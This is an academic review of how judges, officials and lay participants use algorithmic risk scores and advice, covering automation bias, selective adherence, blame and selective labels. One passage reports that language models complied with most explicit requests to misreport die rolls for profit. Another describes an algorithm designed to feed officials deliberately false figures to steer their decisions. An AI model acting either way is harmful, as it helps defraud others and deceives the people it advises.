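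The teacher experiment differs from Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed the aid's errors because they had stopped looking at the gauges. Participants in the teacher experiment were given the contrary evidence, so they did not have to look for it. They would also have shown no difference between the sources if they had given too much weight to bad advice from both. The result is evidence against special deference to algorithms, but it does not show whether officials with a heavy caseload would stop checking.

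In the second experiment, with 904 participants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. They again found no automation bias but did find selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This tendency did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

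Participants seem to have brought their bias to both algorithmic and human advice, so replacing the algorithm with an expert would not have helped. But the algorithm did not remove the bias either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc dispute the view, which they associate with Cass Sunstein and other behavioural scientists, that algorithms can neutralise human prejudice. If officials accept a score mainly when it confirms a stereotype, they can use it as a respectable justification for a decision they were already inclined to make.

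The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' reliance on an algorithm had discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

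That explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparable group of civil servants who had not lived through the scandal. Civil servants may always have handled such advice differently from the general public. They may also have guessed the purpose of a study that mentioned ethnicity and algorithms so soon after the scandal, and answered accordingly. Or the second experiment may have overstated the effect. The third experiment found no such effect even though it had more participants, so a small sample is not an obvious explanation.

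These experiments therefore produced one positive result and one null result. Other researchers have looked for selective adherence in other settings, including Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in a hiring experiment. But the most detailed measurements of how people use the same kind of advice for different groups come from American research on risk scores.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

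Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how lay people use a risk score like those US courts use at bail hearings. They built the score from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom courts had released before trial, so they knew which defendants later missed a court date or were arrested again. The algorithm used the defendant's age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and previous missed court dates. It did not use race or gender, but participants saw both, as a judge would.

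The 554 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each would break the terms of release, with a bonus for accuracy. Some participants saw the risk score and others did not. For every defendant, Green and Chen measured the score's *influence*, which is the weight on advice, *w*, calculated from the two groups' average estimates instead of one person's first and second estimates. The estimates of the group without the score show what people think without advice, which a count of followed flags does not show.

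The average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.25), so participants raised their estimates more readily for Black defendants. Race was still significantly associated with the score's upward influence in a regression that also accounted for criminal record and type of offence.

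The difference is small when measured in predicted risk. The scores in these cases averaged only 11 percentage points above the unaided estimates. Seeing the score raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and the 1.2-point difference was not statistically significant. It became significant when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant, but that analysis treats many predictions by the same person as if they were independent. A judge already close to the threshold might change a decision because of one point, but most judges would not.

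Participants who saw the score also departed from it differently for Black and white defendants. They went above it in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29.2% of predictions about Black defendants and 37.2% of those about white defendants. They matched it equally often for both groups. Race had no significant relationship with these departures once the analysis accounted for the defendants' other characteristics, although the raw percentages look like racial bias. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger, had more prior arrests and convictions, had missed a court date before or were accused of a violent crime.

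The algorithm's score already included facts such as prior convictions. Suppose a defendant's five prior convictions helped raise the score to 50%. A participant who then raises the estimate to 60% because of those convictions has counted them twice. Black defendants in the data had longer criminal records on average, so a participant who double-counts convictions for every defendant will overestimate risk more often for Black defendants. This disparity can arise without stereotyping, and explaining what the score already includes may be enough to correct it.

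Green and Chen call these differences in how people use a score *disparate interactions*. The term covers both selective adherence and double-counting, which comes from misunderstanding how the score works. Despite these differences, participants who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who did not. For both Black and white defendants, the improvement was about 59% of what participants could have gained by adopting the score.

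### Changing how people see the score

Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether the way people receive a score affects how evenly they use it. In the bail part of the experiment, 1,156 new participants each assessed 40 defendants. Some participants received no scores, and the others received them in one of five ways. In all five, participants used the scores differently for Black and white defendants. The table gives the results for three of the five.

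| How participants received the score | Upward influence, Black minus white | Average departure from the score, Black minus white |
|---|---|---|
| As a number beside the profile | 0.38 | 2.3 points |
| As a number, with the true outcome after each prediction | 0.38 | 4.1 points |
| After making their own prediction, which they could then revise | 0.07 | 0.6 points |

When the score was shown as a number beside the profile, its upward influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a far bigger difference than in the earlier experiment. Participants who made their own prediction first used the score much more evenly for the two groups and were the most accurate.

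Part of the improvement in influence may come from how it was measured. Green and Chen compared each final answer with the person's own first answer if they had predicted first, but for everyone else they had to use the average answer of people who had not seen the score. The gap in departures from the score does not depend on that choice, and it fell by about three-quarters, so predicting first probably did help. It is easy to ask a judge or caseworker to record a view before opening the score, although a busy one might enter the first number that comes to mind.

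Two other methods did not remove the racial gap in how participants departed from the score. Participants who saw which facts had raised or lowered the score still tended to go above it for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, although Green and Chen had thought this information might prevent double-counting. Showing participants after each case whether the defendant had broken the terms of release made their predictions less accurate and widened the gap. After seeing these outcomes, many participants began to predict risks of 0% or 100% and matched the score less often.

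### Advice that confirms a first judgement

Experts can also follow advice selectively when no group stereotype is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help close off the area by going to one of two places on a map. A mock AI system recommended one of them, sometimes with an explanation.

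Interviews with other police officers had shown which of the two places officers would choose using their professional judgement. For example, people who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars on a motorway, so officers would expect to wait near the motorway. The system randomly recommended either the place officers would choose or the other one. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

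| Recommendation | Average trust without an explanation | Average trust with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits professional judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against professional judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Overall, trust was about 0.38 points higher for advice that fitted professional judgement. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Advice that went against professional judgement still received average ratings above 4, the middle of the scale. The figures therefore support a milder claim than Selten and colleagues' conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

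The effect on decisions may have been even smaller. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, so a difference of 0.38 points would raise the odds by only about 10%. Officers might also have followed advice they agreed with more often for reasons the trust ratings did not capture, or because they would have chosen that place anyway. Selten and colleagues had included a group of officers who received no recommendation, which could have helped separate these possibilities. They left that group out of the analysis because it was not relevant to their hypotheses.

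The officers' preference for familiar advice can be reasonable. If experience has taught them that robbers use the motorway, they have some reason to doubt a recommendation to wait elsewhere. Selten and colleagues point out that the same habit lets officers resist a faulty algorithm but also prevents a fair one from correcting them. The habit would become discriminatory if the officers' professional judgement included a belief about, for example, which neighbourhoods' residents commit crimes.

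People do not always want advisers who agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants which of three AI advisers they would consult about a dilemma. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that appealed to the participant's own values but recommended a different decision. An adviser that agreed with the participant about both values and decision got 31%, and one that agreed only about the decision got 29%. This result is compatible with the police experiment because people can choose to hear a different view without acting on it. It suggests that operators may be more open to unwelcome advice when the reasons given for it appeal to their values. The explanations that Selten and colleagues tested gave facts about escape routes and did not appeal to values.

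### Operators who trust AI and operators who don't

Operators also differ in their general attitude to AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) surveyed people's attitudes to AI and automation, then invited them a week later to do an apparently unrelated job. The 2,784 participants checked AI-generated suggestions for carbon dioxide figures from tables in company reports. Their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Sceptics caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall than people who favoured automation.

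Beck and colleagues also randomly varied the conditions of the work. Requiring participants to supply a correction for each error they reported made them more likely to leave wrong suggestions uncorrected. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The experimenters could not assign participants' attitudes, so sceptics' results may differ simply because sceptics are more careful people.

Scepticism was useful in this task because participants could check each suggestion against the table it came from. A loan officer cannot look up whether an applicant will repay, so a sceptical one can only rely on their own estimate. If the algorithm is more accurate than that estimate, distrust will make the decisions worse.

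Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates aversion based on beliefs about an algorithm's ability from aversion based on a dislike of choosing algorithms. The distinction matters because, as with discrimination, accurate information can correct a mistaken belief but not a dislike.

Caseworkers' general attitudes to AI can produce a gap between groups through the way an office assigns its cases, even if no caseworker treats the groups differently. In the earlier example of 100 flags in each group, suppose that an enthusiastic caseworker follows 90% of flags and a sceptical one follows 50%, whoever the claimant is. If the enthusiast works in a district where group B is concentrated and handles three-quarters of group B's flags but only a quarter of group A's, the office follows 80 flags in group B and 60 in group A, the same totals as before. Anyone who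 suspects selective adherence from an office's records should therefore check each caseworker's decisions separately, as well as the totals.

### From short scenarios to real offices

Most of this evidence comes from *vignettes*, short written cases in which the researcher controls every detail and so can change a teacher's ethnic background and nothing else. If people then respond differently to the same advice, that change must be the cause. In court records, by contrast, Black and white defendants with the same score may differ in ways that only the judge could see. The profiles that Green and Chen used fall between vignettes and court records. They described real defendants with real outcomes, so defendants of different races also differed in criminal record, and Green and Chen had to separate the effects of the two statistically.

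Vignettes are less informative about how large an effect would be at work. Green and Chen's participants estimated risks but did not decide whether to jail anyone, and they had no courtroom, lawyers or years of experience, so Green and Chen present their results as patterns to look for among judges. Training might make professionals less prone to double-counting, but the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested made worse use of advice than lay people did. The results for civil servants in the third Dutch experiment suggest that officials may not behave like the public, although the scandal makes it hard to say how typical those civil servants were.

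A study that recruits professionals can still have an unrepresentative sample. Local police departments sent the survey by Selten and colleagues to about 400 officers, and fewer than a third gave usable answers. Officers who answer a survey about AI may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. Those who responded generally found the scenarios realistic, rating them 5.24 out of 7 on average.

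An experiment with only a few scenarios also cannot show how habits develop. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in their participants, but they warn that it could become more common as officials get used to algorithms. Officials could equally learn from experience where an algorithm fails. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* considers a model in which judges become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases. If that is right, a trial that shows scores for half of a judge's cases will underestimate the effect of showing them for every case. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, reviews earlier research and describes the relationship between algorithmic input and expert decisions as "highly contextual".

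Participants in a vignette study also do not have to justify their decisions to anyone. Some may act on a prejudice that they would suppress if a supervisor were going to read the file, while others may behave better than usual because they know that researchers are watching. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat repeated their earlier study but randomly made some participants accountable for their decisions in advance. Psychologists have often found that people think more carefully when they expect to justify themselves, but an official in that position may also consider which choice would be easiest to defend.

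## Blame, effort and self-interest in the decision to follow advice

Officials who have to answer for their decisions may choose the option that is easiest to defend, which is often the algorithm's recommendation. This is a preference, but unlike taste-based discrimination, it involves no dislike of any group. Operators may also follow advice to avoid the work of checking it, or reject it because a different decision benefits them more. Others disagree with the goal that the institution built into the algorithm.

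### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

Advice normally affects a decision by changing what the operator believes. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, add that a recommendation can change how bad a mistake is for the operator.

In the model, a designer chooses a rule that turns the algorithm's data into recommendations. A judge then sees a recommendation to release or to detain, combines it with information the algorithm lacks, and decides. The judge can make two mistakes. A needless detention is jailing someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime, and a failed release is freeing someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

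Let *D* be the cost of a needless detention, *F* the cost of a failed release, and *q* the judge's estimate of the defendant's chance of success after taking the advice into account. Detaining the defendant costs *q* × *D* on average, and releasing them costs (1 − *q*) × *F*. Release is therefore at least as good a choice if

*q* ≥ *F* ÷ (*D* + *F*)

If a failed release is four times as bad as a needless detention (*D* = 1, *F* = 4), the threshold is 0.80, as in the earlier examples. At that threshold, the court is willing to detain four people needlessly to prevent one failed release.

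Now suppose the judge expects extra blame, *B*, for a failed release after the algorithm recommended detention. Whenever the algorithm recommends detention, the judge's threshold becomes

(*F* + *B*) ÷ (*D* + *F* + *B*)

With *B* = 4, the threshold is 8 ÷ 9, or about 0.89. In the first bail example, the score lowered the judge's estimate from 0.90 to 0.84, and the judge still released the defendant. A judge who fears blame would detain the same defendant. The advice still gives this judge useful information, but it also raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.89, which makes the decision worse. Leaving blame aside, detention has an expected loss of 0.84 and release only 0.16 × 4 = 0.64.

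This judge read the file and weighed the score sensibly, but an observer might conclude that the judge gave the score too much weight, since a weight above 0.5 would have led to the same decision. Training judges to recognise the algorithm's errors would not solve the problem.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when operators face more blame for going against recommendations, they follow them more often, and the quality of their decisions stays the same or falls. If the blame is severe enough, operators depart from the advice only when they are certain. A recommendation can then lead to worse decisions than no advice, because the operator sets aside good private information to follow a weak prediction.

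McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra penalty from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so it can arise without critics. Operators who judge results against what the recommended decision would have produced, and who feel losses twice as strongly as gains, respond to a detention recommendation exactly as the judge with *B* = 4 does.

In another version of the model, every override burdens the operator, whatever the outcome. This may happen if officials have to justify overriding a recommendation but not following it. Garzcarek and Steuer (2019), in *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists*, say this is typical of tools like Austria's system for scoring job-seekers. An operator may then follow a recommendation that they know is wrong. Fear of blame for mistakes would not have that effect, because an operator who is certain the recommendation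 is wrong would not expect overriding it to be a mistake.

### Blame for one mistake but not the other

When a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see that the release went wrong, but a defendant whom the judge detained needlessly cannot prove that they would have behaved well. McLaughlin and Spiess see the same imbalance in medicine, where doctors face more lawsuits over missed diagnoses than over unnecessary tests, and in hiring, where a firm never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

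Judges can face unequal blame even without an algorithm. The table shows how different amounts of blame change the threshold if *D* = 1 and *F* = 4.

| Blame for a failed release | Blame for a needless detention | Chance of success the judge requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 |

If defendants' chances of success are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00, blaming the judge only for failed releases raises the share of defendants the judge detains from 60% to 78%. Blaming the judge equally for both mistakes would overcorrect, because the judge would treat a needless detention as more than half as bad as a failed release, instead of a quarter as bad. Blame leaves the threshold unchanged only if it is proportional to the harm each mistake causes.

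A recommendation can also protect the judge from blame. If the algorithm recommended release and the defendant then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. Full protection would lower the threshold from 0.89 to 0.80, even if the judge learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested whether recommendations affect decisions beyond the information they provide, using bail decisions made in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had access to risk scores when, in June 2011, a new policy began recommending that they not set money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method did not change, so the policy should have had no effect if recommendations matter only as information. Albright compared the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants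 with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and by about 40% among defendants close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Some of this increase could have come from judges who began considering the scores only when the policy required it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases, and concluded that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% near the boundary. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a risk score.

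The evidence that the recommendations had an effect of their own is stronger than the evidence about why. Albright considers the results consistent with judges feeling less liable for mistakes. But judges may also have read the policy as a statement of what the state wanted, or used the recommendation as a convenient default for a decision they make in minutes.

Judges' behavior around elections also suggests that blame matters. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan contests became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra detentions apparently did little for public safety.

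### When withholding a recommendation helps

If a recommendation to detain makes judges too cautious, the designer can give it less often. The designer can also give no recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain.

Suppose 100 defendants have a score of 0.75, so the algorithm would recommend detaining all of them. From their files, the judge correctly works out that 60 have a 0.85 chance of success and 40 have a 0.60 chance. The judge fears blame only for failed releases that go against a recommendation, with *B* = 4 as before.

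| What the judge sees | Needless detentions | Failed releases | Total cost, excluding blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation to detain | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| No recommendation | 24 | 9 | 60 |

When the judge sees the recommendation, he or she requires a 0.89 chance of success before releasing anyone, and therefore detains everyone. Without it, the judge requires only 0.80 and releases the 60 better prospects, of whom nine fail. Withholding the recommendation reduces the total loss by a fifth. Withholding it would make no difference if critics blamed the judge for every failed release, whatever the algorithm had recommended, because the threshold would stay at 0.89.

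The judge in this example also has to know that a missing recommendation means a middling score. For a defendant with a score of 0.30, private information would rarely justify release, so withholding the advice would lose useful information for little gain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if operators face no extra blame when they get no recommendation, some rule for withholding advice does at least as well as both the operator alone and the algorithm alone. But if operators would otherwise see the full risk score and don't fear blame, withholding the score can only make their decisions worse.

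Withholding advice can help for reasons other than blame. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 1,083 participants chose whether to hire or reject 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to decide correctly 76% of the time. All engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but they were unsure about applicants for sales and communications.

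| Algorithm's recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess for every applicant | 76.2% |
| Best guess, withheld for two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants only, shown for everyone | 81.6% |

Withholding some advice worked better than always giving the algorithm's best guess, but the most successful algorithm always gave advice. Its designers had tailored its recommendations to the applicants about whom participants were unsure, and participants could override it for engineers. The experiment shows the value of designing advice around what operators already know. Because nobody blamed participants for overrides, it does not test whether withholding advice relieves fear of blame.

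Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment and found that showing the AI's full assessment was best when a person made the decision. Participants gave the AI too little influence, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, whereas McLaughlin and Spiess's case for withholding risk scores applies to operators who follow advice too readily. Where automation was possible, the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the uncertain cases to people. Showing people the AI's assessment in those cases made almost no difference.

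### Saving effort

Checking advice takes the operator's time but mostly helps other people. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to check each one. Finding an error then takes 400 minutes on average, nearly a full working day. That day is well spent for a claimant who would otherwise lose their benefits, but the caseworker has to find the time. If the algorithm improves until only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours on average.

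An organisation that needs a person to keep making an effort might prefer a less reliable algorithm. In the model of Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, such an organisation is more likely to give that person authority over the decision and to invest less in the AI's reliability. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

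The effect was much weaker in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but this barely reduced the quality of their own information. An employer should therefore measure how much checking its staff do before it buys a worse algorithm to keep them alert.

Giving less advice may also make the remaining advice less tiring to consider. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 participants eight personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions among the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two. Participants who considered themselves financial experts accepted this advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had withheld advice earlier, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the other participants,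 acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had withheld advice (68.1% against 73.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the mental effort of repeatedly comparing advice with their own judgement. Both groups received sound advice, so better advice cannot explain the response. But the instructions told participants with the selective AI that it would offer advice when its input was likely to be useful. Experts may have accepted more of its advice because they believed this and were less tired.

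### Personal gain

The lender in the earlier example gains $300 from a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.70. A loan officer who cares about the lender's profit but also earns a $50 commission on every loan will approve anyone above 0.65. This officer overrides a recommendation to reject an applicant at 0.67 and follows a recommendation to approve one at 0.72. The officer overrides only recommendations to reject, and whenever the algorithm recommends approval, the officer can collect the commission and cite the algorithm as the reason.

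The best evidence on AI and self-serving behaviour concerns people who give instructions to a machine. In the experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Some reported ten rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

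| How participants reported or gave instructions | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie explicitly, for example by telling the machine to report a two as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating morally easier because people never have to say what they want done. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method of instruction was available, and they were honest about as often as participants in the first experiment.

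Köbis and colleagues also let participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model to carry out. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. However, people often refused to cheat, even though complying would have earned them more. Three of the four models tested complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully, and the fourth complied with 79%. All four date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates may not hold for current models. Explicitly forbidding misreporting at the end of the instructions was the most effective way to reduce compliance.

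Köbis's participants delegated the act by choosing the goal, and the machine then made the false report, whereas an operator receives the algorithm's advice first and then makes the decision in their own name. A recommendation may make a selfish decision easier for the commission-earning loan officer to live with, much as the dial did, but the delegation experiments do not test this. A direct test would pay operators for approving applicants they know are unsuitable, and compare how often they approve them with and without a recommendation to do so.

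### When is a preference a distortion?

Albright points out that the same predicted risk can lead to different recommendations, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An operator may reasonably disagree with the designer about that, even when the prediction is perfect.

Suppose one judge considers a needless detention twice as bad as the designer does, so *D* = 2 and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Another judge agrees with the designer but becomes more lenient just before lunch, when that judge's threshold also falls to 0.67. Late in the morning, both would override a recommendation to detain a defendant with a 0.75 chance of success. The first judge would make the same decision at nine o'clock and could defend it in a written opinion. The second would have detained the defendant at nine, and could not justify the release by saying that it was almost lunchtime.

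Irrelevant factors also affect real judges. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (Xu and Dean, 2023) cites studies that found that hot weather and a local sports team's recent defeats affected judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) offers suggestive evidence that judges who perform poorly are more likely to overreact to highly salient events.

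A preference can be consistent without being legitimate. The loan officer always wants the commission, and a judge may always fear bad press, but neither could properly give this as a reason for the decision. The reason must also fall within the official's legal authority. US bail law aims for the lowest bail that will ensure court appearance and public safety. Judges can disagree about needless detentions under this law, but a judge who ignored public safety altogether would not be applying it.

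Some preferences are harder to classify. McLaughlin and Spiess describe research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges resisted harsh recommendations for young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac suggested that the judges were following a long-standing norm of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If so, the judges were applying a value that a prediction of reoffending leaves out. If an elected judge detains more people before a vote and fewer soon after, it is difficult to believe a claim that the judge was respecting the voters' values.

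One view is that the official accountable for a decision should make the value judgements it involves. The judge hears the case and is legally responsible for the outcome, whereas few people may know who chose the algorithm's threshold or why. In Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil calls the question of whom to jail philosophical and political, and says "an algorithm is the opposite of a conversation." On this view, a judge who overrides the algorithm out of concern for liberty is doing the job properly.

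The reply is that a defendant's freedom should not depend on which judge happens to be sitting. Suppose one judge requires a chance of success of 0.67 and another requires 0.80. If defendants' chances are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00, the first judge would release about 27% of defendants whom the second would jail, even if both judges were honest, accurate and free of prejudice.

Designers could try to remove such differences by adjusting the advice to the operator. Xu and Dean analyse an algorithm that learns how a particular person responds to recommendations, then alters them to produce the decision the designer wants. In one example, a loan manager treats a true repayment probability of 0.80 as if it were 0.67, so the algorithm reports 0.94. This corrects a misunderstanding of probability, but the same method would cancel out a judge's considered concern for liberty. It also requires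 giving officials figures that the designer knows are wrong. Once officials realise this and respond strategically, the algorithm can convey only rough information.

Fear of blame can have a similar effect without any deception. McLaughlin and Spiess note that when the operator and designer have different goals, blame for overrides may improve decisions from the designer's point of view. If the judge who values liberty (*D* = 2) expects extra blame of 4 for failed releases against advice, the threshold for defendants whom the algorithm recommends detaining rises from 0.67 to 0.80, the level the designer wanted. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the designer or the judge had the right to set the threshold.

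A legislature or a court could instead decide openly how many needless detentions it will accept to prevent one failed release. Judges could still disagree with the algorithm about a particular defendant's risk, and a judge who thought the ratio gave too little weight to liberty could argue for changing it for everyone.

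## Telling useful knowledge from bias when operators override

An override based on private information can look the same as one based on a mistake, as in the earlier example of four judges who received the same file. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how defendants behave after release, and that information doesn't exist for many defendants.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

This gap in the records is the *selective labels* problem: the decision itself determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

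Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants because they are likely to miss court. A judge releases 40 of them, and 14 of the 40 (35%) miss court. Whether the judge chose well depends on what the other 60 would have done if released. If none of them would have missed court, the rate for all 100 would have been 14%, and the judge released the riskiest defendants. If all 60 would have missed court, the rate would have been 74%, and the judge chose very well.

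Researchers can narrow this range if courts assign cases to judges at random, because each judge then sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a more lenient judge gets another 100 defendants like these and releases 95, of whom 28 miss court. The rate for all 100 must be between 28% and 33%, depending on what the other five would have done. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extend the trend across judges. For example, if 28% of released defendants miss court when judges release 80% of them, and 29% do when judges release 90%, extending the trend gives an estimate of 30% when judges release everyone.

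The estimate is only as accurate as the trend it is based on. If even the most lenient judge detains half of the defendants, researchers have to guess about many people whom no judge would release.

### Comparing a judge with chance and with the algorithm

Suppose we know that 30% of the 100 flagged defendants would miss court if released. If the judge had picked 40 of them at random to release, about 12 would have missed court. Of the 40 the judge did release, 14 missed court, so the judge's selection was worse than chance. The other 16 who would have missed court must be among the 60 in jail, a rate of only 27%, compared with 35% for those released.

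A gap of two missed court dates could easily be bad luck, since the number in a random group of 40 typically varies by about 2.3 in either direction. If the judge had released 400 of 1,000 flagged defendants and 140 had missed court, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the gap would be 20 and the typical variation only about 7.

A judge should do better than the algorithm as well as better than chance. An algorithm usually gives some of the people it flags higher risk scores than others, so it could also choose 40 of them to release. The table adds invented results for the algorithm and for a second, well-informed judge.

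| Who chooses the 40 defendants to release | Number who miss court | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A judge with useful private information | 8 | 20% |
| The algorithm, releasing those with the lowest scores | 10 | 25% |
| Chance | 12 | 30% |
| The judge in the example | 14 | 35% |

Everyone in the table releases the same number of people, so general leniency cannot explain the differences. A judge who overrides only because their threshold is lower would release the 40 people with the lowest scores, just as the algorithm would, and 10 of them would miss court.

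A result above 10 could come from mistaken beliefs, dislike of a group or noise, and the comparison does not show which. But noise alone cannot make a judge worse than chance on average, so a judge who is consistently worse must be relying on something misleading or pursuing another goal.

### Bail decisions in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that New York City judges decide whether to release defendants based on predictions of whether they would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether machine learning could improve such decisions. One of their solutions to the problem of selective labels relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges.

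The method starts with defendants whom lenient judges released, because their outcomes are known. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk and picks the riskiest ten to jail. If 12 of the remaining 80 miss court, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved. But the method can only test additional detentions, not the release of people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

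In one policy simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell in the simulation. None of these results were measured in a court that had adopted the algorithm.

The simulation compared the algorithm with judges who decided without it. A judge with a risk score might do better than either by following it in ordinary cases and overriding it only when the file contains something unusual.

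### Sixty-two judges with the same algorithm

Angelova and colleagues tested that possibility in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had used risk scores for years. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

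The judges usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The researchers had copies of these reports, so they could see most of the private information available to the judges. Defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random.

Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released (standard error 1.0 percentage point). They made similar estimates for defendants below each risk score, which showed how the algorithm would have done at any judge's release rate.

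On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm (standard error 0.5). Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions at the same release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year. They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69% did worse than chance. The 90% estimate is fairly precise, but the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who did worse than chance could be from about 40% to nearly all.

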